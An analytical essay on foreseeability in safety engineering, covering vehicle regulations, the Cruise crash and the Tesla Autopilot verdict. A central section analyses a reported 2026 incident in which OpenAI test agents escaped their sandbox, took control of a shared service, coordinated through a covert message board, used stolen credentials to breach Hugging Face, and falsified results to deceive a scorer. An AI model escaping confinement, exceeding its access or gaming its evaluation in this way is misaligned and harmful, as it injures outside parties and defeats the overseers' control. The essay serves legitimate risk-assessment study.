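The simulated driver sets a minimum standard. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires an automated system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and the annex notes that such a system may be able to prevent some collisions that a person could not. For situations without a specific formula, the regulation requires the system to reduce risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

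The regulation defines "preventable" with some precision, but for "reasonably foreseeable" it mostly lists situations. Besides the three manoeuvres, the list includes a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. None of these provisions specifies how rare a situation must be before it stops being foreseeable.

### Observed traffic and unknown scenarios

ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, uses traffic data to define what is foreseeable. Engineers record real traffic, describe each kind of manoeuvre by a few measurable quantities, and require the system to handle the observed range of values. They can exclude the most extreme values, and the cut-off is an explicit policy choice. Suppose they film 10,000 cut-ins, and the other car leaves a gap of more than 5 metres in all but ten. If they exclude the most extreme one in a thousand, a cut-in at 6 metres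 is foreseeable and one at 3 metres is not.

This works well within a single kind of manoeuvre. If the next cut-in comes from the same traffic, the chance that it will be tighter than all 10,000 recorded ones is about one in 10,000. But a pedestrian thrown in from the next lane is a different kind of event from a cut-in, so engineers would need a separate category for it before they could measure its range. They would be unlikely to create one for something they had never seen or imagined.

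ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for harm that systems cause without malfunctioning, classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the system copes | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | No harm results | Search for these scenarios, and show that few remain |

Under this standard, developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can list the known ones, but to estimate how many unknown ones remain, they need statistics on how often new scenarios turn up.

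### From the crosswalk to the first impact

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the collision from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) published the report with many passages blacked out. The Cruise car and the Nissan waited side by side at a red light and set off when it turned green. The pedestrian then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal.

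| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| 4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in front of the Nissan, with oncoming traffic blocking her way |
| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
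| 0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |

The learned software that predicted other road users' movements was reasonably accurate at first. It correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the car's lane in time, so the car kept accelerating as she crossed. Just before she stopped, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

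After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car lost track of her and recognised her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so this was the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers.

### Could a careful driver have avoided the first impact?

The answer depends mostly on when the careful driver would have recognised the danger. Regulation 157 defines that moment for a car that drifts out of its lane or brakes hard, but not for a collision in the next lane. The table combines the recorded speeds with different assumptions about the driver. Exponent calculated the braking deadline in the third row, and the other results are rough calculations.

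| Driver | Danger recognisable from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's driver (brakes after 1.15 seconds) | Her landing in the lane | Hits her before braking |
| Regulation's driver | The Nissan hitting her | Stops about 25 feet short |
| A machine that brakes at once | Her landing in the lane | Just stops in time |
| Exponent's driver (reacts in 2 to 3 seconds at night) | The Nissan hitting her | Stops in time only if braking starts within about 2.2 seconds |

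Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. That is defensible for a driver at night who is slow to understand an unexpected event. But Regulation 157 describes a skilled driver who reacts in 1.15 seconds. If the Nissan's impact counts as the first sign of danger, that driver would stop some distance before reaching her. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether a careful driver should brake on seeing a car hit someone in the next lane. Most people would probably say yes, but knowing where she landed may influence their answer.

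Exponent's summary also says that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the same report's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been soon enough, since the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that. Koopman complains that the report keeps changing its standard of comparison, from an expert robot to an inexperienced one to an ordinary human driver. He recommends assuming that Cruise's published reports show the company in the most favourable light. He is a long-standing critic of the industry, but the report's figures support him on this point.

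The Cruise car could also have approached more slowly. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, which Koopman thinks may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If it had instead held 13.5 mph from the moment she left its lane, it would have been about 43 feet away when she landed, assuming she landed in the same place. The regulation's driver could have stopped from that speed in about 36 feet, even without reacting to the Nissan. The margin is small and the calculation is approximate, but this modest precaution, taken before anything had gone wrong, might have been enough to avoid hitting her.

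### Was the first impact foreseeable?

In an internal discussion that Koopman quotes, Cruise's staff said it was unreasonable to expect the Nissan to speed up, hit the pedestrian and flip her into the Cruise car's lane. They were right when the event is described in that much detail. A traffic data set of the kind that ISO 34502 calls for would probably contain no such event, and a test team that included it would also have had to include thousands of equally strange ones.

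Koopman describes a more ordinary danger. If the pedestrian had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back across the Cruise car's path to reach the pavement. Anyone watching a busy crosswalk would see people turn back, and a careful driver slows down for someone stranded between lanes of moving traffic because they might do so. Slowing down would also have helped when she came back into the lane in a way nobody had imagined.

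The 2023 version of *UN Regulation No. 157* moved in this direction by requiring "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, such as pedestrians, when a critical situation could become imminent. This requirement does not depend on a list of every way a pedestrian can enter a lane, but it is much harder to test than a cut-in at a stated speed and distance, because a car that anticipated every possible danger would hardly move.

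The first impact probably fails the test if the event to be foreseen is a pedestrian stranded in the next lane re-entering the car's path, and passes if it is another car throwing her there. The first description is wider and seems better for judging the design, because it leads to a precaution that Cruise could have taken.

### Why the car dragged her

The dragging had causes of its own. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In this case four conditions had to hold together, as inputs to an AND gate:

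- The pedestrian is under the car.
- The software concludes that the impact was on the side. The car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could see only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane.
- The software does not recognise that the car is already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, because its map mislabels the edge of the lane.
- The car moves off without waiting for a person to check.

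Removing any one of the last three would probably have prevented the dragging. Exponent named the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause, and the map error as a contributing factor. It did not examine why Cruise had let a car move by itself after hitting a person, because reviewing the company's safety systems and culture was outside its task. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted to avoid blocking traffic, which had brought it heavy criticism. That was a real concern, and pulling over is often safer after a minor scrape. But remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, so waiting for them would have blocked the road only briefly.

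The car stopped because the pedestrian's body had impeded one of its wheels. The software did not register that anyone was there, but it detected that the wheel was turning differently from the others and treated this as a malfunction. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

This hazard was much easier to foresee than the first impact. Any ambulance crew could have told Cruise that people end up under cars. Cruise had also recognised that its response should depend on where the impact was, and a HAZOP team that applied "wrong value" to the location of the impact would have had to ask what happens when the software misclassifies a frontal collision as a side one. The trigger, a person lying too low for the lidar to detect properly, was less obvious. But a rule to stay still after hitting any person would have worked even if nobody had foreseen that trigger, as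 long as the rule didn't depend on where on the car she had been hit.

Regulation 157 has a simpler rule for the period after a collision than for the period before it. The original text requires a vehicle to come to a standstill after any "detectable collision", whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Cruise's car detected a collision and stood still for a twentieth of a second. A lawyer could argue that this met the wording of the rule, but hardly that it met the purpose. Another clause forbids the vehicle from moving off by itself after it stops at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre, the routine for stopping when the driver does not take over.

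The 2023 version replaced the standstill rule with a requirement that a system respond as national traffic rules require to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise. Exponent, the consultants that Cruise hired, conceded that an alert driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Even on Exponent's account, therefore, the dragging fails under either version.

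### One recurrence in 10 to 100 million miles

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software of 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise marked the cause "NR", for "not reported", and Waymo later left the same field empty. The remedy was a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The report mentions neither the map error nor the decision to move without waiting for remote staff.

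In the fuller text, its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Companies seldom publish such a figure. Cruise reached it after spending about three weeks reviewing past driving data and simulating comparable circumstances.

To turn such a rate into the chance of at least one event, multiply it by the miles driven to get the expected number of events, and then calculate

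chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number)

If Cruise's range is right, the expected number of such events for a fleet that has driven 5 million miles is 0.5 at the higher rate and 0.05 at the lower one. The chance of at least one event is 39 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

A single event is weak evidence of which end of the range is closer to the true rate. One event in 5 million miles is statistically compatible with any rate from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Cruise's narrower range must therefore come mostly from its simulations, so it is only as reliable as their assumptions about how people fall and what the sensors detect.

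An event at this rate seems unforeseeable to a private motorist, who would meet it once in 800 to 8,000 years when driving 12,000 miles a year. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would meet it between once every five weeks and once a year. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". It was rare per mile, but a company that planned to drive hundreds of millions of miles could expect such events.

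Road testing is also a slow way to prove that such a fault is gone. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without an event, and without any significant change to its software, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the fault occurs less than once in 100 million miles. Simulation is much quicker, but someone must first think of the scenario. Cruise could probably have made a similar estimate before the crash if anyone had asked what the software would do after hitting a person lying down.

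### How often something new turns up

Engineers can't simulate a scenario that nobody has thought of, but they can estimate how often such scenarios will appear. The method is called Good–Turing, after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, who had suggested the idea to him. The chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and sorted them into types, 40 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about

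40 / 10,000 = 0.4 per cent.

This works because the next encounter is in nearly the same position as one picked at random from the 10,000 and compared with the other 9,999. The picked encounter's type is missing from the others only if it was one of the 40 that occurred once, which has a chance of 40 in 10,000. The next encounter therefore has nearly the same chance of being of a new type.

This holds only if the next encounter comes from the same mix of traffic. The result can change when the operator moves to another city, as with the underwater vehicle's error rates, which engineers weighted by kind of input. Most new types are harmless. If one new type in 50 is dangerous, the fleet will meet a new danger about once in 12,500 encounters. But nobody can observe that fraction directly, and the dangerous types may well be rarer than the harmless ones.

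Like coverage, the estimate depends on how engineers divide the encounters into types. Here are four ways to divide the same 10,000 recordings, with invented counts.

| Types divided by | Types seen exactly once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pedestrian is in the car's lane, beside it or elsewhere | 0 | About 0% |
| Position, direction and speed, in broad bands | 40 | 0.4% |
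| The same, plus clothing, posture, lighting and what other vehicles are doing | 3,000 | 30% |
| The exact sensor recording | 10,000 | About 100% |

All four results are correct for their own divisions. A company could use the first to argue that its testing was nearly complete, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the third to argue that the testing had barely begun.

One sensible way to choose types is to group scenarios that call for the same action. A pedestrian who turns back and one whom another car throws into the lane would then be the same type, because slowing down early helps with both. This keeps the list short and shows designers which safeguards they need.

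But the Cruise collision also shows that such a list can hide important differences between scenarios. A car that has hit a person should stay still whether the person was standing or lying down, so both cases fall under one type. The two cases produce very different lidar data, however, and the Cruise software got the impact location wrong because the pedestrian was low on the ground. Ten thousand simulated impacts with standing pedestrians would have made that type look thoroughly tested. Test engineers therefore also need to divide scenarios by what changes the system's errors, but with a learned component they often discover those divisions only after it has failed.

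### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two instruments it adopted, UN Regulation 185, governs the approval of vehicles from four-wheeled light vehicles to lorries and buses, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, sets parallel technical requirements, and the proposal for it covers the whole task of driving.

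The new rules rely much less on a fixed list of manoeuvres. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The proposal for the parallel instrument calls for simulation, track tests and real-world tests, then monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

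This suits driverless cars on city streets better than three motorway scenarios and a pedestrian crossing at walking pace, but a regulator can no longer settle a dispute just by simulating a driver who brakes after 1.15 seconds. Much will depend on how manufacturers divide up the scenarios in their safety cases. An assessor can check this by dividing the same recordings differently and seeing how far the coverage falls. Assessors can also use monitoring. If a manufacturer claims that new types of encounter make up 0.4 per cent of all encounters, its vehicles should report about four in every thousand. A much higher rate would mean the claim was wrong, and assessors would probably find this out well before most of the new types had hurt anyone.

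## The Hugging Face intrusion by AI agents, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that run commands on a computer, read the results and choose the next command. The harm was a security breach rather than a physical injury, but the case differs from those of cars and aircraft in another way. Analysts of those systems could still assume that the system cannot change its own operating limits, such as the roads a car is approved for. That assumption did not hold for OpenAI's agents, which were confined to a closed environment without internet access but could act on the software that was supposed to keep them there.

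### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion on 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

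The two reports largely agree on what happened. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95 per cent of those that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

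All the agents obtained software packages from the same internal service. From 8 July, some of them used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they entered its production systems, using weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software and login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They took more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

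Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems.

### Impossible tasks, persistence and messages

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": some tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal.

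The evidence for the first condition is strong. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved are 22 per cent of the total, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. METR also names impossible tasks as a cause, but cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited as intended. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 22 per cent. The developers may have overestimated, or models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route, which OpenAI's scoring did not check for.

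Impossible tasks are still a poor choice of root cause, because OpenAI concedes that it cannot ensure that every problem in training runs of this size has a solution.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent obtained the program and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI's review of past runs found that such cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during the training that led to the research model. Agents sent unauthorised messages at a fairly constant rate, but a sharply rising share of those messages contained data the agents should not have shared with each other.

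METR could not check any of this. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The NTSB also did not examine the learned component's training after the Tempe crash, but it had set the limits of that investigation itself. OpenAI, whose agents caused the Hugging Face incident, helped to set the limits of METR's investigation, so the account of the deepest causes depends on OpenAI's own statements.

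### What the agents were looking for

The reports differ most over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. ("Wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and what they then did.)

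Many of these agents would have had little use for answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that in under four hours they found a universal cheat that let them work out the secret string for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and took it to mean that a scorer would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the string in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat appear legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how the check worked.

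OpenAI was not running that check. According to METR, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings they already had. The intrusion therefore depended on the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring. Telling them how they were scored might have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would then have received false scores, perhaps without noticing. Keeping the agents off the internet would have protected Hugging Face regardless of what they were looking for.

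METR's finding is persuasive because the agents' actions fit their written reasons, but it is less certain than a finding by people who had read everything. Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The agents may also have had mixed aims, since OpenAI's records show an agent searching Hugging Face in May only for a missing file.

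### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI's chronology makes it possible to separate what its logs contained from what its staff had noticed.

| What agents did | First in the logs | First noticed by staff, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another | 12 May | Around 26 May |
| Reached the internet without permission | 26 May | Around 26 May |
| Used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials | 13 May | No date given before 20 July |
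| Took administrator control of the shared service | 26 June | 5 July |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 20 July |

The three conditions that OpenAI calls an unexpected confluence had already occurred together in May. An agent in training needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these messages to get onto the internet. The combination may have been rare in any single run, but it was in OpenAI's logs six weeks before the July tests.

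On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the volume of agent activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. Engineers rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The first transcripts METR examined begin at about 21:00 UTC that evening. OpenAI's first record of renewed internet access is from three hours later.

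OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" on 5 and 6 July to the leaders in charge of incident response, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. The rebuild erased the old messages, but the research model had been in training while the earlier message board existed and had probably learned from it that such boards were useful. Agents running on that model soon found another way to build one.

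Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In the responders' defence, the alerts that mattered are easy to pick out once the outcome is known, and OpenAI's report does not give the number of alerts they handled in a normal week or how many proved harmless. This defence is weaker for 5 July than for 27 June, because by 5 July the responders knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over part of the system meant to confine them. They did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to keep the tests switched off for longer, and delaying a benchmark costs far less than closing a power station.

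### What was public

Outsiders could have described the general danger. About ten years earlier, OpenAI itself had published work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented dozens of incidents involving agents from all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) had listed as hazards both harmful coordination between AI systems and safety measures that hold in testing but that a system later gets around.

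In the same paper, Wisakanto and colleagues criticised the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, which define levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each level requires. They thought the frameworks concentrated on misuse and particular technical abilities, and neglected interactions between systems. If they are right, a company could follow its framework closely and still have no entry in it for a thousand agents helping one another to cheat.

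The public information that agents sometimes escape and cheat was too general for Hugging Face to act on, because it applied to every AI company and every website. It would have helped Hugging Face to know that one company's agents had been using exposed Hugging Face credentials since 13 May. This information was in OpenAI's logs, much as the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate was in TEPCO's files, and in both cases the people at risk did not have it.

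OpenAI could have foreseen that agents unable to finish a task would use the shared service to contact each other and get out, and that they might then use stolen credentials on Hugging Face. This general prediction would have been more useful than a detailed one. Nobody could have predicted the full event, in which about 700 agents broke into a company to learn about a check that did not exist.

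### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Jackson and colleagues' claim that classical methods need failure modes specified in advance applies more strongly to these agents than to cars. A fault tree gives a barrier a fixed probability of failing each time something challenges it. These agents tried one approach after another and told each other what had worked, so the probability rose during the test. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such systems to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

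They nevertheless want to keep an adapted form of probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's combination of fault trees, event trees and estimated frequencies. Their argument predates the workshop paper by a year but can be read as a reply to it. They accept that nobody can list every harm, but argue that a structured search should find more than benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Those methods reveal only the failures that testers happen to elicit. The workshop paper calls their framework robust and defensible, but this is not an independent opinion, because Wisakanto co-wrote both papers.

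The framework has four main steps:

1. Describe the system under four headings: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what it can reach and use) and impact domains (whom or what it could harm).
2. Take each item in turn, suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while the rest stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. Then examine how the items interact.
3. Trace the pathways from these items to harm, and backwards from harm to the items.
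4. Place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, and record the assumptions and uncertainties.

A workbook combines the results into a report card. The framework gives up detail for breadth, on the principle that choosing the right question matters more than the quality of the answer.

The second step looks promising when applied to OpenAI's tests. An assessor considering "access to the shared package service" would have to ask what an agent could do with everything the service technically allowed. One answer is that it could write as well as read, and so leave messages. The framework also covers harm from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted. A list of malfunctions would omit this intrusion, because it resulted from the agents' competence.

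But varying one item at a time would not have been enough, because the intrusion required impossible tasks, persistence and messages together. The framework does include interactions between items, but 50 items form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Its most specific entries are only examples, and assessors have to add their own, so someone would still have had to think of the right combination.

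The broad bands can still guide decisions. Suppose that in June an assessor had put the chance of a given agent starting a message board at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. In a test with 30,000 agents, between 3 and 30 would be expected to start one, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 95 per cent or higher, so the tenfold uncertainty hardly affects the decision. A trial with 100 agents would have had only a 1 to 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, which supports the criticism of selective testing.

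The calculation treats the agents as independent, which is reasonable until one of them starts a message board and they begin to influence each other. Of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, usually without justification, and that a model with just ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. They also discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. In their standard form, these networks cannot directly represent a feedback loop like the one on the message board, where each discovery attracted more agents, which then made more discoveries.

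The result of an assessment also depends on how the assessors define the system. OpenAI had built strong safeguards for its products. In its preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software of those products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. If the same reduction applied to starting a message board, the chance of at least one in a 30,000-agent test would fall to between 3 and 26 per cent. That is much better, but still worrying for a company that runs many such tests. However, the research model was never going to be a product. An assessment that defined the system as "the model as released" would have left it out, even if the assessors had worked thoroughly through the four headings.

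None of this shows that the framework would have caught the problem. A fair trial would use only documents from before the event, as would a fair trial of the hazard search that researchers tried on a depot like Buncefield. The trial here should also compare the framework with ordinary red-teaming. The best evidence that agents would do this came from logs of their runs, which nobody had searched thoroughly. A structured list might have been most useful as a guide to what to search for.

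### STPA when the agents give orders

STPA looks for unsafe commands and does not require an explanation of how the model works. Jackson and colleagues cite a review that considers how to adapt STPA, fault trees and FMEA to advanced AI. STPA's four steps apply to this case as follows.

| Step | OpenAI's hacking tests |
|---|---|
| Name the loss | Agents damage systems outside the test |
| Draw the control loops | Staff start and stop runs, network controls allow or refuse requests, and alerts and logs go back to staff |
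| Find unsafe commands | Staff do not stop a run in which agents are communicating, or they restart tests too early |
| Find scenarios that lead to them | Responders see the message board, but the leaders who decide on a restart do not know about it |

Both unsafe commands occurred, and the scenario closely matches OpenAI's account of early July. A team could have written this table in April without knowing anything about software vulnerabilities. The table leads to simple precautions, such as a rule that any contact between isolated agents stops the run. OpenAI has since adopted a similar precaution. If its staff receive an alert about agent behaviour and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

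The diagram of control loops is the weaker part. A diagram based on OpenAI's design would have shown no line between agents, because the design kept them apart. Yet METR found that one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and that other agents passed its orders on. Agents had therefore become controllers of other agents. They also gained control of the shared service, so a correct diagram would need arrows from the agents to the equipment meant to restrain them. An analyst could have found these paths by drawing every physical connection, whatever its purpose, but only if they doubted that the isolation worked. STPA's success at the fertiliser plant is weak evidence for how it would perform here, because gas valves do not set up their own control loops.

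### The records a causal analysis needs

In late July, before its own investigation had begun, METR proposed a standard procedure for incidents like this one. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would log every case of agent misbehaviour and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators, ideally independent of the company, would ask which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use had produced them.

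In its investigation at OpenAI, METR answered seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. The investigation did not cover three others from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators spent six days on site and needed several kinds of records.

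| Record | What it helps to establish | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | How discoveries spread | At least 95% of those sent through the shared service, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Transcripts with the agents' reasoning | What the agents were trying to do | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board |
| The time of each action | Which event came first | Estimates, checked against 20 exact times |
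| The model itself | Whether the behaviour changes when a condition is removed | No access to the main model |
| Training records | Where the behaviour came from | Out of scope |
| Records of staff decisions | Why the tests continued | Out of scope |

Unlike a car's sensor log, the transcripts can contain falsehoods written by the system under investigation. At least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, contained results that the agents had falsified while practising ways to deceive the scorer. The examples METR found were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out better forgeries that left no trace. Investigators of future incidents will therefore need a second record, kept on equipment that the agents cannot reach, to compare with the transcripts.

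METR's lack of access to the model matters more for identifying the root cause. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could replay the sensor data through new software. The equivalent here would be to rerun the same tasks many times in a properly closed environment, changing one condition at a time, such as by removing the impossible tasks or the shared service. OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident, which was prudent but prevented METR from running such experiments. OpenAI did compare existing runs, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. Those two effects are difficult to separate without an experiment, because an agent with an impossible task will usually keep working until its allowance runs out.

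## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and the law of foreseeable harm

A court has to decide who pays for an accident even if nobody can explain why the machine behaved as it did. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Autopilot can steer within a lane and keep a set speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The part that recognises signs, vehicles and people was almost certainly machine-learned, but the two sides argued mostly about the driver and what Tesla should have done about people who drive as he did.

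### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles from his office to his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with little lighting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction, hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

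The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee overrode it. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off. By then the car was about 150 feet from the Tahoe, and it would have needed roughly 160 feet to stop even with the brakes already fully on.

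McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. If he had looked up, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, away. He testified that he knew the car would not stop for signs but had expected it to stop for a parked car.

### The design and warning claims

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee separately and sued Tesla. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car badly or failed to warn drivers properly. She wrote that McGee's admission did not make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

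The plaintiffs alleged three design defects:

- Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not intended it. The owner's manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this.
- Autopilot judged whether drivers were attentive from their hands on the wheel and did not use a camera to watch them.
- The car braked automatically only for obstacles in its own lane.

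There was strong evidence that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to certain roads. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, testified for the plaintiffs that other carmakers already used geofencing, which stops drivers from switching on a driver-assistance system outside set areas (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025). The Tesla itself capped its speed at 45 mph off the highway, so its software could evidently distinguish between types of road. Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs had not identified any comparable 2019 car with all three features. That may be true, but a carmaker could have added geofencing without the other two.

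Tesla also had a record of McGee's inattention. After repeated warnings, Autopilot gives the driver a "strikeout" and switches off. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he could restore Autopilot by putting the car in park and then back into drive. If a strikeout had lasted for the rest of the trip, he would have reached the junction without Autopilot.

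It is less certain that this would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The jury had to infer that McGee would probably have kept his eyes on the road if he had known he was steering.

The claim about braking was probably the weakest. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, makes this point. Uber's engineers had the same worry about false alarms in Tempe.

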